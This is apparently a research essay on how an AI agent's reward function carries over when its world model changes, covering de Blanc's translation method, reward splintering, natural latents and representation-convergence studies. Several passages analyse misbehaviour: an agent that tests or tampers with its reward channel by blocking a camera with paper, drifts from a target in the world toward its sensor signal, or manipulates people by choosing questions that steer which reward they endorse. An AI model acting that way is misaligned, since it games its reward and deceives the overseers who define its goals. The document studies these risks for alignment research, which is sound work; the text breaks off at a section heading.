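The agent's goal was to stand at the right end, so its old rewards were (0, 0, 0, 1). The translated rewards are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent goes to the new right end, as de Blanc thinks it should. The observations make this part easy, because only one cell in each model looks like a right end.

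The cells in between all look alike. Suppose the old reward was for standing in cell 2. Its translation is (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), so the agent should stand in new cell 2, and gets about half the reward for standing in new cell 3. But old cell 2 was both next to the left end and two steps from the right end, and in the longer corridor these are different cells. If the reward came from a charging pad two steps from the right end, the pad is in new cell 3, and the agent now goes to the wrong place. The 0.503 is the number that gave the best match between the two models' predictions, not the probability that the pad is in new cell 3.

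Even the best match is imprecise for the middle cells. In the new model, a step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. The translated old model predicts old cell 3, which φ⁻¹ turns into new cell 3 with probability 0.283 and new cell 4 with probability 0.715. This column adds ln(1/0.283), or about 1.26, to the total. New cell 3, translated into the old model and back, returns as itself only 28% of the time, so De Blanc's observation that this round trip nearly recovers a state is true of the end cells but not of this one.

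De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. One advantage, though, is that a programmer could write a reward function for one model and translate it into a family of models the agent might later adopt, all before switching the agent on.

### States that can trade places

De Blanc's method compares states only by how they behave, and two states can behave identically while R gives them different values. Suppose the old model has states *a* and *b* that produce the same observations, have the same chances of leading to each other state, and are equally likely to follow any given state and action. If we exchange *a* and *b* in both maps, the old model's matrices look the same, so the total mismatch doesn't change. But R∘φ changes if R(*a*) and R(*b*) differ. The method therefore can't distinguish the right translation from one that gives *a*'s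 reward to *b*.

The missing friend from Wentworth's essay fits this description. Suppose your model contains the states "my friend is happy" and "my friend is unhappy", which you value at 1 and 0. You think the two are equally likely, and you will never hear from your friend. If you move to a new model with the same two states, there are two perfect translations, and one of them swaps the states, so that you want your friend to be unhappy.

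The equal odds matter because exchanging the two states adds no mismatch only if the probabilities of entering them match as well as the probabilities of leaving them. Unequal odds break the tie, but they can break it the wrong way. Suppose your old model gave "happy" a probability of 0.6 and "unhappy" 0.4, and you then learn something that reverses the two numbers. The method ignores names, so it matches the likelier new state with the likelier old one. "Unhappy" becomes the state you value, so ordinary evidence about the odds has reversed your values. This matching has a total mismatch of zero, while the correct translation has a mismatch of about 0.16 for each action in the model.

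An agent could avoid this by keeping track of which new states came from which old ones. De Blanc's rule against using names makes sense for learned models, whose states have no names. But an agent that made its new model by splitting or extending the old one has this information, and the method doesn't use it.

### Translating the magic box

The magic box example shows when a translated reward follows the feature and when it follows the signal. To simplify the calculation, the box here displays only 0 or 1. In the old model, the state is a single number *n*, which the agent observes and which stays constant, and the reward is R(*n*) = *n*. In the new model, each state is a pair (*b*, *c*), where *b* is the display's value and *c* is the camera's, and the agent observes *c*.

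The undisturbed states (0, 0) and (1, 1) translate into 0 and 1 without mismatch. The difficult state is (1, 0), where the display shows 1 but a piece of paper with a 0 on it is in front of the camera. If φ assigns probability *p* to *n* = 1 in this state, the translated reward is also *p*. The agent has the distal hypothesis if *p* = 1 and the proximal one if *p* = 0.

The observation term favours the camera. The agent observes 0 in this state, and the translated old model predicts 0 with probability 1 − *p*, so the mismatch is ln(1/(1 − *p*)), which is smallest when *p* = 0.

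The transition term can favour the display. Suppose the paper always falls off by the next step, whichever of its *k* actions the agent takes, and the display still shows 1. The new model then predicts (1, 1), and the translated old model predicts (1, 1) with probability *p*. Each action adds ln(1/*p*), which is smallest when *p* = 1. If paper gets in the way so rarely that transitions into this state hardly matter, the best translation minimises

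*k* ln(1/*p*) + ln(1/(1 − *p*)),

and the answer is *p* = *k*/(*k* + 1).

The reward for (1, 0) is 1/2 with one action, 2/3 with two, and 9/10 with nine. The agent ends up with a blend of the two hypotheses, and the weight on the display falls as the number of actions grows. Adding a few buttons that do nothing would therefore make the agent's reward more distal. This effect is an accident of the formula, which adds up transitions over all actions but counts observations once.

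If the paper never comes off, the number on the display never affects anything the agent observes. The transitions then give no reason to choose 1 over 0, so the observation term determines the choice and *p* = 0. The display was favoured in the earlier case only because it predicted what the camera would later record.

A second camera with a clear view would help. Suppose the old model allows each camera to misread the number occasionally, at the same rate. If one camera reads 1 and the other reads 0, the two readings together fit *n* = 1 and *n* = 0 equally well, so the observation term becomes neutral. If the paper then falls off, the transitions favour the display outright. Extra ways of observing the feature can therefore affect the translation even if the reward still arrives through one channel.

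### Rewards that splinter

A reward of two thirds doesn't show that there were two clear candidates. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, would rather have the agent keep the candidates separate and notice that they disagree. To set this up, *Technical model refinement formalism* defines a model as a set of features F, a set of environments E in which it applies, and a probability distribution Q. For a gas, the features might be pressure, volume, temperature and amount, and Q would express the ideal gas law.

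Armstrong says that a new model refines an old one if a map *q* sends some of the new environments onto all the old ones, and the new model is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy. This is looser than the meaning of "refinement" used so far, because the new model may also include situations that fall under no old state. For example, a better gas model also includes the volume that the molecules take up, which differs between gases and which *q* leaves out. A *refactoring* of R is any reward function on the new features that gives the old value R(*q*(*e*)) for every new environment *e* where *q* is defined.

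R usually has many refactorings in the new model. Armstrong borrows an example with two imaginary kinds of object: rubes, which are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night, and bleggs, which are blue, furry eggs that glow. The old model contains only colour and texture, and R counts red objects. The new model adds shape and glow. R can then become a count of red objects, smooth objects, cubes or objects that don't glow, or any weighted mixture of these counts whose weights add up to one. All of these give the same reward in a world of ordinary rubes and bleggs.

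If one red, furry, dark cube is added to a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, a count of red objects includes it and a count of smooth objects doesn't. One can always create such a disagreement by inventing a rule such as "red objects except this one", so Armstrong considers only *natural* refactorings, which have a simple definition and roughly match the old reward. A refinement *splinters* R if two natural refactorings differ by more than some tolerance. Armstrong doesn't fix what counts as simple or how large the tolerance is, so splintering is a matter of degree. The magic-box reward would splinter badly under almost any choice of the two, because "the number on the display" and "the number the camera sees" are both simple and differ as soon as something blocks the view.

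An agent can face the same choice without a change of ontology. An image classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs already receives pixels that show both colour and shape. The labels fit either feature, so the classifier has to choose between them when it first sees a white cat. An ontology change makes the problem worse because the agent may have been unable to describe the alternatives when it formed its hypothesis.

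Armstrong also found that the order of the changes matters. Suppose colour and shape always go together in training but vary independently elsewhere. If an agent that knows only about colour moves into the wider world, its reward naturally carries over as a count of red objects. If it then learns about shape, that count naturally carries over too. Neither step is ambiguous. But an agent that went directly from the training model to the final one would find two candidates, red objects and cubes. Armstrong concludes that an agent should always check for splintering by comparing its latest model with a model of the training environment, instead of relying on its most recent translation.

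The same thing could happen with the magic box. An agent whose model has a single number *n* is in a world where paper sometimes blocks the camera. Its model doesn't include the camera, so *n* follows the agent's readings. By the time the agent learns to distinguish the camera from the display, *n* clearly matches the camera, not the display. The agent reaches the proximal hypothesis through a series of faithful translations, and it can discover the other candidate only by going back to the original data.

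Once an agent has several candidates, Armstrong suggests it act conservatively, for example by judging each plan by the lowest score any candidate gives it. Say the agent can either improve the world until the display and the camera both show 0.6, or leave the world at 0.4 and hold a paper with a 1 in front of the camera. An agent that averaged the two hypotheses equally would score the first plan 0.6 and the second 0.7, so it would use the paper. A conservative agent would score them 0.6 and 0.4, so it would improve the world.

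Armstrong offers a formula for how much is at stake. Give each candidate *r* a weight *f*(*r*) that shrinks as *r* becomes more complex or fits the known rewards less well, and let *m*(*r*) be the most the agent could expect to score if *r* were its only goal. The measure is

Σ *f*(*r*)*m*(*r*) − *m*(Σ *f*(*r*)*r*),

which is the gap between pursuing each candidate separately and pursuing the weighted mixture. In the example, with weights of a half, the first term is half of 0.6 plus half of 1, or 0.8, and the second is 0.7, so the gap is 0.1. If one plan were best for both candidates, the gap would be zero and the agent could carry on. A large gap would tell it to slow down or ask someone.

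This kind of caution protects the display only if the display hypothesis is still among the candidates. The agent that lost that hypothesis through a series of small translations would have only one candidate and a gap of zero.

Some features never appear in a list of candidates because they never varied in training. An AI trained to tell happy people from sad ones has seen only people, so it might replace them with cheerful robots. Armstrong's remedy is to add a term α log Q(*e*) to the reward, which lowers the reward for situations that would have been unusual in training. With α = 1 and natural logarithms, a one-in-a-thousand situation gets about 6.9 points less than a near-certain one. The term would presumably also penalize covering a camera with paper. But if the date is one of the features, everything that happens after training is unusual. The designers would therefore have to choose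 which features may change, which requires foreseeing which changes are harmless.

The agent can also ask people which candidate they meant, ideally about the cases where the candidates conflict most. This is probably the most sensible of the proposals, but Armstrong points out that if two questions would lead people to endorse different reward functions, and the agent can predict this, it can choose its own reward by choosing the question. He suggests giving the agent examples of manipulative and honest questions, but accepts that a capable enough agent could manipulate that training too. The agent also has to identify the people in its new world model. *Ontology identification*, an article on the diamond agent, gives the example of an agent whose goals define programmers as things made of carbon atoms, but whose new physics contains only quantum fields.

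### When one ontology can express another's rewards

Armstrong's definitions deal with new models that offer too many ways to continue a reward, but a new model might also offer none. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out exactly when one ontology can express the rewards of another. They want to help AI systems learn from people who may misunderstand what the AI did, so one ontology belongs to a person and the other to a model of that person. But the algebra applies to any two ontologies that describe the same histories.

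Let ξ be a complete history of states and actions. Lang and Forré treat an ontology as a function λ that turns ξ into a list of numbers, each measuring the strength of one feature in that history. If R is a list of weights for how good each feature is, the value of the history is the weighted sum λ(ξ)·R. A second ontology λ̂ can express every reward that λ can if some matrix Ψ turns the new features into the old ones, so that λ(ξ) = Ψλ̂(ξ) for every possible history. Then λ(ξ)·R = λ̂(ξ)·ΨᵀR, so the translated weights are ΨᵀR, where Ψᵀ is Ψ with its rows and columns swapped.

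The reward function is easy to carry over in the isotope example. The old feature is the total amount of carbon, the new features are the amounts of carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14, and Ψ adds them up. The new reward function therefore gives each isotope the same weight that the old one gave carbon.

The observatory robot is a better test, because its old category "planet" isn't a union of new ones. Suppose the new features are the time its telescope spends on planets in general, on the earth and on the sun. The old feature equals the first minus the second plus the third, so Ψ exists, and the translated reward is 1 for planets, −1 for the earth and 1 for the sun. Now suppose the new ontology records only time spent on planets and on stars. It records time on the sun and time on Sirius the same way, but only the sun counted as a planet in the old ontology, so no Ψ exists and the new ontology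 can't express the robot's old reward.

People give feedback on what they believe happened, which may differ from what happened. Lang and Forré therefore add a function ε that gives the feature strengths a person believes are present after each observation, and they require the same Ψ to translate those beliefs too. If it does, the new model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the old one could, and they say that the new model *covers* the old one.

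A model that covers an ontology can express the right reward, but the feedback may not be enough to identify it. Lang and Forré define the remaining ambiguity as the set of differences between the true values and other values that would have produced the same feedback. They prove that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the model it covers. If the covering model has no ambiguity, any reward it can express that reproduces the feedback gives every history its true value.

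In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person's mistake leaves the reward function ambiguous. The person rates four pieces of code based on four features: vulnerability to attack, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a vulnerability, but the person doesn't notice it. The ratings then contain no information about how the person feels about vulnerabilities, so even a function that rewards them fits perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that the person does notice removes the ambiguity, even though the person still misjudges the earlier piece. This works because Lang and Forré assume that the learner knows what the person believed about each piece.

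Their other example is an exact translation like R∘φ. A robot hand and a button each occupy one square of a two-by-two grid, and the hand can move in four directions or press. This makes 16 states and 80 combinations of state and action. The person doesn't care how the scene is oriented, so rotated and mirrored versions count as the same, which leaves 11 combinations. A map *h* sends each of the 80 to one of the 11. The person watches from below and can see presses but not how far up the grid anything is.

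Suppose the learner knows that only presses can earn reward. If it allows any such reward over all 80 combinations, the reward remains ambiguous. For example, adding 1 to the reward for pressing in one state and subtracting 1 in its mirror image would leave the person's feedback unchanged. If the learner allows only rewards of the form R∘*h*, which treat rotated and mirrored scenes alike, the ambiguity disappears. So inheriting old values by default helps when the distinctions that a finer model adds don't matter. The learner has to know in advance that they don't, because it can't learn this from the feedback.

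When an agent changes its own model, the formalism assumes the answer to the hardest part, because the function λ must give each old feature a strength in every possible history, including histories that the old model couldn't describe. In the magic-box world, the old feature *n* needs a value when paper covers the camera. If *n* means the display, Ψ picks out *b*, and if it means the camera, Ψ picks out *c*. Both translations are exact. Lang and Forré can reasonably assume that a person's concepts have a definite application, even if the person may be unable to work it out. There is much less reason to assume this about a model with one number in it.

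### An agent that never changes its ontology

One could object that this problem won't arise, because an agent whose starting probabilities and reward function R share one ontology will never abandon that ontology. Every hypothesis it can consider uses the same terms. Surprising evidence may confuse the agent or lead it to a more elaborate hypothesis in those terms, but R still applies to the new hypothesis without translation.

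This is right about agents of that kind, and it means de Blanc's crisis depends on how the agent is built. But it guarantees only that R always has a value, not that R keeps its target. The standard counterexample is the diamond agent that can think only in classical atoms, imagines it is in a simulation, and tries to make diamonds outside it. As *Ontology identification* notes, an agent that gives zero probability to universes made of quarks behaves the same as one that believes in them and values them all equally. The diamond agent's reward function never changed, yet the agent is indifferent to every diamond in the real world.

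A more general ontology avoids false physics but makes R hard to write. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs. A move from classical to quantum physics shifts probability from some programs to others, like any other update. But there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program. *Ontology identification* gives the example of a program that predicts AIXI's webcam by simulating a whole universe in which a civilisation evolves and works out what the webcam will see. A reward function for diamonds would have to find that civilisation and read its thoughts. AIXI can interpret only the inputs a program predicts, which include the reward signal.

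Learned models tend to have a fixed format and changing contents. Dreamer's latent state, for example, can keep the same number of components throughout training while what each component responds to changes. The reward predictor takes those components as input, so the change causes the same problem as replacing the list of states, even if one describes it as a change in parameters rather than in ontology. This can happen long before an agent discovers any new physics. *Ontology identification* predicts that an agent will find a more efficient way to represent diamonds well before it changes its mind about what diamonds are made of.

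The article's suggested compromise is to limit the agent to hypotheses in a rich causal language with objects, causes and categories. Such a language could still describe a great range of worlds, and a reward function could refer to "the cause of this picture of a diamond", which has no clear meaning when the hypothesis is an arbitrary program. The hope is that the best explanation of the agent's observations would already contain a category for diamonds that the reward function could locate. The approach could fail if the simplest causal model turned out to simulate some other kind of program.

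## Which features can be recovered from any later model

Designers can't inspect a world model that their agent hasn't learned yet. If the agent's reward function depends on diamonds, they would like to know in advance that every reasonable successor to its current model will still determine what counts as a diamond. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out which features have this guarantee. De Blanc's method searches for the best translation map between two given models, while Wentworth and Lorell ask when a translation must exist, regardless of the new model's internal structure.

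### Two models that make the same predictions

Suppose two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂. They give every combination of values the same probability, but each explains the observations with their own latent variable, and the two latents may have nothing obvious in common. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the worry that different theories can make all the same predictions. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers. When a single agent changes its world model, Alice's model is the old one and Bob's is the new one.

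Which features can be recovered depends on two properties, one of which is mediation. A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once you know its value. Suppose you flip a coin of unknown bias ten times, and then ten times more. The first ten flips help you predict the next ten only because they tell you about the bias. If you already knew the bias, they wouldn't help, so the bias mediates between the two batches. Wentworth and Lorell require both Alice's and Bob's latents to mediate, so each model must fully explain why X₁ and X₂ are related.

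A feature is *redundant* if X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of a photo of the bicycle, since any one patch shows it. The coin's bias isn't redundant across batches of ten flips, because ten flips give only a rough estimate.

A *natural latent* has both properties. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it very precisely from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the state of a distant chunk by examining this one in detail.

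### Why a mediator determines whatever is redundant

The main theorem is that any latent L that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines any feature F that is redundant across them. Suppose instead that for some value of L, F could be either red or blue. X₁ and X₂ each determine F, so each could indicate either color. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given L, there would be some chance of X₁ indicating red while X₂ indicated blue. That can't happen, because both always indicate the true value of F.

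Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines Alice's. If both are natural, each determines the other, so they are the same variable under different labels.

Alice's guarantee also requires redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ must each determine her latent. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known. If the guarantee covers every latent Bob could use, then X₁ must determine Alice's latent. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ must determine it too.

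Only redundancy matters for a reward function, because neither half of the argument used the fact that Alice's latent mediates. An agent rewarded for red bicycles therefore has the guarantee even if colour leaves other similarities between the patches unexplained. A redundant latent that also mediates is a natural latent, which is the largest feature with the guarantee in the sense that it determines every other redundant feature.

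The happiness of the missing friend in Wentworth's earlier essay fails this test, because a later model can explain everything you observe without determining whether your friend is happy. The same is true of the happiness of ghosts. The theorem therefore covers only part of what people value, and excludes some of the cases that made the pointers problem seem hard.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

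Few features are perfectly readable from each of two observations, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. Write H(F | L) for the average uncertainty about F that remains once you know L, and I(X₁; X₂ | L) for the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once you know L. Then

H(F | L) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | L) + H(F | X₁) + H(F | X₂).

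The first term on the right measures how far mediation fails, and the other two measure how far redundancy fails. If all three are small, L nearly determines F. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem in a few lines of algebra, whereas Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams.

In their worked example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The example tests how well the coin's bias determines the first median. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, and the first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same median, so it leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median.

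We can check this figure roughly. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so substantial doubt remains only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has probability 0.06, and the doubt is then about one bit. Wentworth and Lorell's general bound, which includes the redundancy error twice, is 0.12 bits. Counting the two batches separately, as in the formula above, gives 0.058 bits.

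### The display and the camera

Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss reward channels, but their theorem applies easily to the magic box. Let X₁ be the number on the display and X₂ the number the camera records, each either 0 or 1. An "observable" here can be any variable that both models contain and make the same predictions about, whether or not it reaches the agent's sensors.

If the display and the camera always agree, their shared number *n* is redundant, since you can read it from either. It also mediates, because knowing *n* leaves nothing more to learn about either one. So *n* is a natural latent, and every later model that meets the conditions determines it.

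This doesn't settle which of the two places the reward belongs to. A later model could use either the display's number or the camera's as its latent, and recover *n* perfectly from it. The two versions disagree once a paper covers the camera, but the theorem allows both. The old model gave this situation a probability of zero, and a function that is correct with probability one can take any value there.

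The problem is worse if the old model already allowed the display and camera to disagree. Suppose all four (display, camera) pairs have some chance of occurring. A redundant feature must have the same value in (0, 0) and (0, 1) because the display is the same, in (0, 1) and (1, 1) because the camera is the same, and in (1, 1) and (1, 0) because the display is the same. It therefore has the same value in all four cases, so a reward function can't use it to distinguish between them.

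The approximate theorem still applies if disagreements are rare. Suppose each number is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and they differ 1% of the time, whatever the display shows. Knowing one then leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* proves more generally that any feature computed from X₁ and X₂ has redundancy errors no greater than the uncertainty each of them leaves about the other. By this standard, the display's number and the camera's number are both approximate natural latents, and practically the same one.

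But "the camera is wrong" is also a feature computed from the two numbers, and it passes too, with errors of 0.08 bits, even though neither number alone gives any information about whether the camera is wrong. The errors are small only because the camera is rarely wrong, which leaves little uncertainty to begin with. An error in bits is averaged over the situations the model expects, so a small one can hide a complete failure in rare situations. This matters for an agent that can act, because it can make a rare situation common. If it always held a randomly chosen number in front of the camera, the camera would leave a full bit of uncertainty about the display, so the guarantee would no longer rule anything out.

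### A feature with many witnesses

More cameras give a stronger guarantee that the display's number can be recovered. Suppose ten cameras watch the display, and each misreads it 10% of the time, independently of the others. Let X₁ be the readings of five cameras and X₂ the readings of the other five. Five readings leave about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the display's number. By the formula above, any later model that fully explains the relationship between the two groups must leave at most 0.09 bits of uncertainty about that number. With only one camera in each group, the bound would be 0.94 bits, which guarantees little because the number carries only one bit in total.

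A later model may not preserve an individual camera's mistakes. The other five readings contain no trace of them, and a model that kept only the display's number as its latent would lose them. This result favours the distal feature over a proximal one. The same reasoning applies fairly well to ordinary objects. An apricot has a look, a weight, a smell and a taste, and a later model that explained why they go together would have something that matched "apricot".

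A hypothesis about the reward as it arrives doesn't need such a guarantee, because the theorem assumes that the old and new models share their observations. The guarantee for the display means only that the new model determines the number it shows, whether or not reward depends on that number.

### What the guarantee assumes

An agent usually adopts a new world model because it predicts something differently, so a better successor will often violate the assumption that the two models agree. Wentworth and Lorell's approximate theorem allows errors in mediation and redundancy but still requires exact agreement about X₁ and X₂.

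There is a partial way around this, because the main proof needs only one probability distribution, which can be the new model's. Suppose the agent used to identify a feature from X₁ by one test and from X₂ by another. If the new model still predicts that the two tests nearly always agree, the feature is redundant under that model too, so the new latent determines it. This holds even if the new model predicts far more than the old one about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell similarly suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts compatible with theories nobody has invented yet.

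This helps with apricots more than with the magic box. Suppose an agent has always recognised apricots by look or by weight, and then learns that wax apricots exist. If the wax ones are lighter than real ones, look and weight now disagree about them, and the agent has to decide which feature it meant. If they weigh the same, look and weight still agree, and the surviving feature includes wax apricots. With the box, the guarantee needs the display and camera to agree, but the agent learns that they can differ.

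Alice and Bob also have to divide their observations into the same parts, and the division can determine which feature gets the guarantee. Suppose the ten cameras never misread the display, but all their readings pass through one recorder that someone could tamper with. If X₁ is five of the readings and X₂ is the other five, the natural latent is the recorder's output. Every reading matches that output even during tampering, but the display's number matches it only when nobody has tampered. Adding cameras wouldn't help, because their readings would pass through the same recorder. Copies of a reward number in several memory cells have the same problem. To get a guarantee for the display, the designers need observations that bypass the recorder, and Wentworth and Lorell offer no rule for choosing them.

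Which features can be recovered also depends on the data. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of a field of tall yellow sunflowers and short red tulips, where species is a natural latent between height and colour. If somebody painted all the tulips in the world blue, we would have to change our model, because a latent is natural only relative to a particular dataset. An agent that pursues reward changes the data it later learns from, so a latent that is natural in its current data may not stay natural.

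Even when all the conditions hold, we know only that a function exists, not what it is. If Bob's latent is a patch of raw pixels, the function that extracts the bicycle's colour is an image-recognition program, and somebody has to write or train it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents.

Finally, many pairs of observables have no natural latent, even an approximate one. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given some quantity that each of them determines. A looser definition requires only that the latent contain nothing about one observable that the other lacks. This definition allows the latent to include irrelevant random noise and is easier to check in data. In August 2026, Lorell proved in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* that whenever a latent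 of the looser kind exists, one of the strict kind exists too, with total errors at most 1,771 times as large. An earlier proof of a similar result contained a mistake, so a computer checked every step of this one.

Contributors to the discussion of Lorell's post have since reduced the constant to 96. That is still too large to be very useful, because errors of 0.01 bits in the looser latent could mean errors of 0.96 bits in the strict one. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true constant is near 2, which would reduce the errors in the strict latent to 0.02 bits.

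World models also have more than one latent. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) describes Sam Eisenstat's theory, which covers models with many latents, each attached to the observations it influences. For example, points on a page might fall into four clusters, which themselves form two groups. A good model has one variable for each cluster's centre and another for each group's centre, and attaches each variable only to the points it affects. If two models do this perfectly, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other and the more general latents above it. The agreement result for natural latents is a special case. But for a model to be perfect in this sense, every single observation must reveal all the latents above it, which is at least as demanding as redundancy.

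### Do trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell think agreement on concepts is largely the default in practice, and cite neural networks as part of their evidence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which is that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network processes images and another processes text. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes from that input. One of their tests finds the ten nearest neighbours of an image in a vision model and of its caption in a language model, then counts how many image-caption pairs appear in both lists.

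Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They repeated the comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images, and found that some measures give larger networks higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. This happens because wider networks produce more chance similarity, and deeper ones offer more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

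This correction removed most of the evidence for convergence in overall geometry. The correlation between one standard measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. As capability increased, the networks' representations became more similar in which items were close to each other, but not in how close they were.

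*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that the agreement isn't only local. For each model, the team linked all 1,024 items into the shortest possible network, then counted how many links two models had in common. The number of shared links also rose with capability, and it tracked the neighbour score very closely across the 204 pairs. Agreement on distances was again weak. When a 1% mismatch in length reduced a shared link's weight by nearly two thirds, less than 6% of the original agreement was left.

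All of this is consistent with the natural latent theorem, which guarantees that one latent is a function of another but not that distances match. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of models that includes image classifiers and many language models. If two such models make exactly the same predictions, and their representations are varied enough, the representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. But the paper shows that if the predictions are only almost the same, the representations can be far from linearly related.

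Their proof arranges the classes around a circle, in a different order for each model. Cats might sit next to dogs in one model and next to lorries in the other. As both models become more confident, their predictions become nearly identical, but the arrangements stay as different as before. Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in real networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. In experiments on artificial data, however, wider networks had more similar representations. The predicted category can still be read from either model, so an agent rewarded for cats could find them in both. An agent whose reward varied smoothly with position in the old representation would have trouble applying that reward to the new one, where the classes are arranged differently.

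The evidence closest to an agent's situation comes from *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), in which Li, Ma and colleagues trained world models on five simulated control tasks, such as moving through a maze and handling a rope. Each model took its input from a different, fixed image-processing network and learned to predict what would happen next. Over ten rounds of training, the predictors that used transformer-based image networks mostly grew more alike, while the one that used ResNet, an older design, remained different from them. Training for longer didn't steadily increase the similarity.

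Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, and trained only small adapters to connect them. A combination of DINOv2 and SigLIP, two of the image networks, succeeded 90% of the time on the maze task. On a harder task with a wall, it succeeded 62% of the time, while the original models succeeded 90% and 86% of the time. When the first layers came from a third model, MAE, success on the wall task fell to 2% or less. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to MAE being a weaker planner on that task, since an adapter can't supply information that the first layers never captured. The models learned side by side from the same environment, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent replaces its model after discovering something new.

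Networks that represent their inputs similarly may still process them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found a CKA similarity of 0.875 before the models reached a decision and 0.274 afterwards. Gröger and colleagues showed that raw CKA scores can be inflated, but a drop this large is hard to dismiss.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that the kind of similarity measures used to support the platonic hypothesis can't solve the disjunction problem of why a state represents a cow and not "a cow or something that looks like one". For instance, comparing two networks on undisturbed magic boxes couldn't reveal that one tracks the display and the other tracks the camera. The paper recommends studying how a network uses a representation in a task.

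## How the reward signal can replace a target in the world

A new world model may still determine the number on the magic box, but the agent may stop attributing its reward to that number. Remarks by de Blanc and Cohen, taken together, make an argument that this will often happen. As the agent's ontology grows, the hypothesis about the signal becomes more plausible relative to the hypothesis about the world, until the agent adopts it instead.

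### Why a growing ontology can favour the signal

De Blanc points out that designers could avoid ontological crises by defining an agent's goals over its inputs, which stay the same when its ontology changes. Hutter did this with AIXI, which always tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

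In a discussion of Armstrong's work on splintering, one commenter recommended writing a reward function only in terms that every later model will keep, and limiting those terms to sensor readings and motor commands. De Blanc had rejected more or less the same approach. The commenter added that in an agent that learns from reward, the reward signal is the only reading whose meaning designers try to keep fixed at all times. Following this advice would prevent splintering, but it would mean giving up on targets beyond the sensors.

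An agent's inputs can change if someone replaces its sensors. De Blanc assumes the sensors stay the same and leaves open what should happen if they don't. But an agent may revise its world model many times before anyone replaces a sensor.

A hypothesis that keeps its target through every change of world model could still be too complicated for the agent to give it much weight. On Hear This Idea, Cohen argues that this obstacle shrinks once the agent has to understand cameras and computers for its work. The description length of a reward hypothesis is the number of bits in its shortest description, given the agent's world model. An agent that favors simplicity can give a hypothesis with a description length of *k* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

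If the agent's world model doesn't include cameras, the proximal hypothesis has to contain a description of the camera, which takes many bits, while the distal hypothesis doesn't need one. Once the agent has learned about cameras in order to predict other things, the description is part of the world model that both hypotheses share, so the proximal hypothesis only has to refer to it.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this can make:

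| | Cost in the old model | Cost in the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Distal: reward is the number on the box | 5 bits | 12 bits |
| Proximal: reward is the number the camera sees | 40 bits | 10 bits |
| Odds, if both fit the rewards equally well | 2³⁵ to 1 for the box | 4 to 1 for the camera |

In the old model, "the number" was a basic term, so the distal hypothesis was very short. In the new model, the agent has to specify which of many objects displays the number, which adds 7 bits. The proximal hypothesis becomes 30 bits shorter because the camera is already in the model. The agent used to favour the distal hypothesis by about 34 billion to 1 and now favours the proximal one by 4 to 1, although no reward has contradicted either.

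The new odds also give the agent a reason to run a test. Cohen assumes that an advanced agent weighs what it could learn from an experiment against what the experiment costs. Suppose that holding a piece of paper in front of the camera costs the agent one unit of reward, and that learning that the proximal hypothesis is true would let it gain *G* units. With the old odds, the test is worthwhile only if *G* is more than about 34 billion. With the new ones, the proximal hypothesis has a probability of 0.8, so any *G* above 1.25 is enough. (An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may still not bother, as Cohen notes, because the test would use up too much of the time it cares about.)

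The test favours the camera, and the distal hypothesis fits the result only with an exception for a blocked view. If the exception takes 8 bits to state, the distal hypothesis now takes 20 bits and the proximal one still takes 10, so the odds for the camera rise to 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

### How the weight moves

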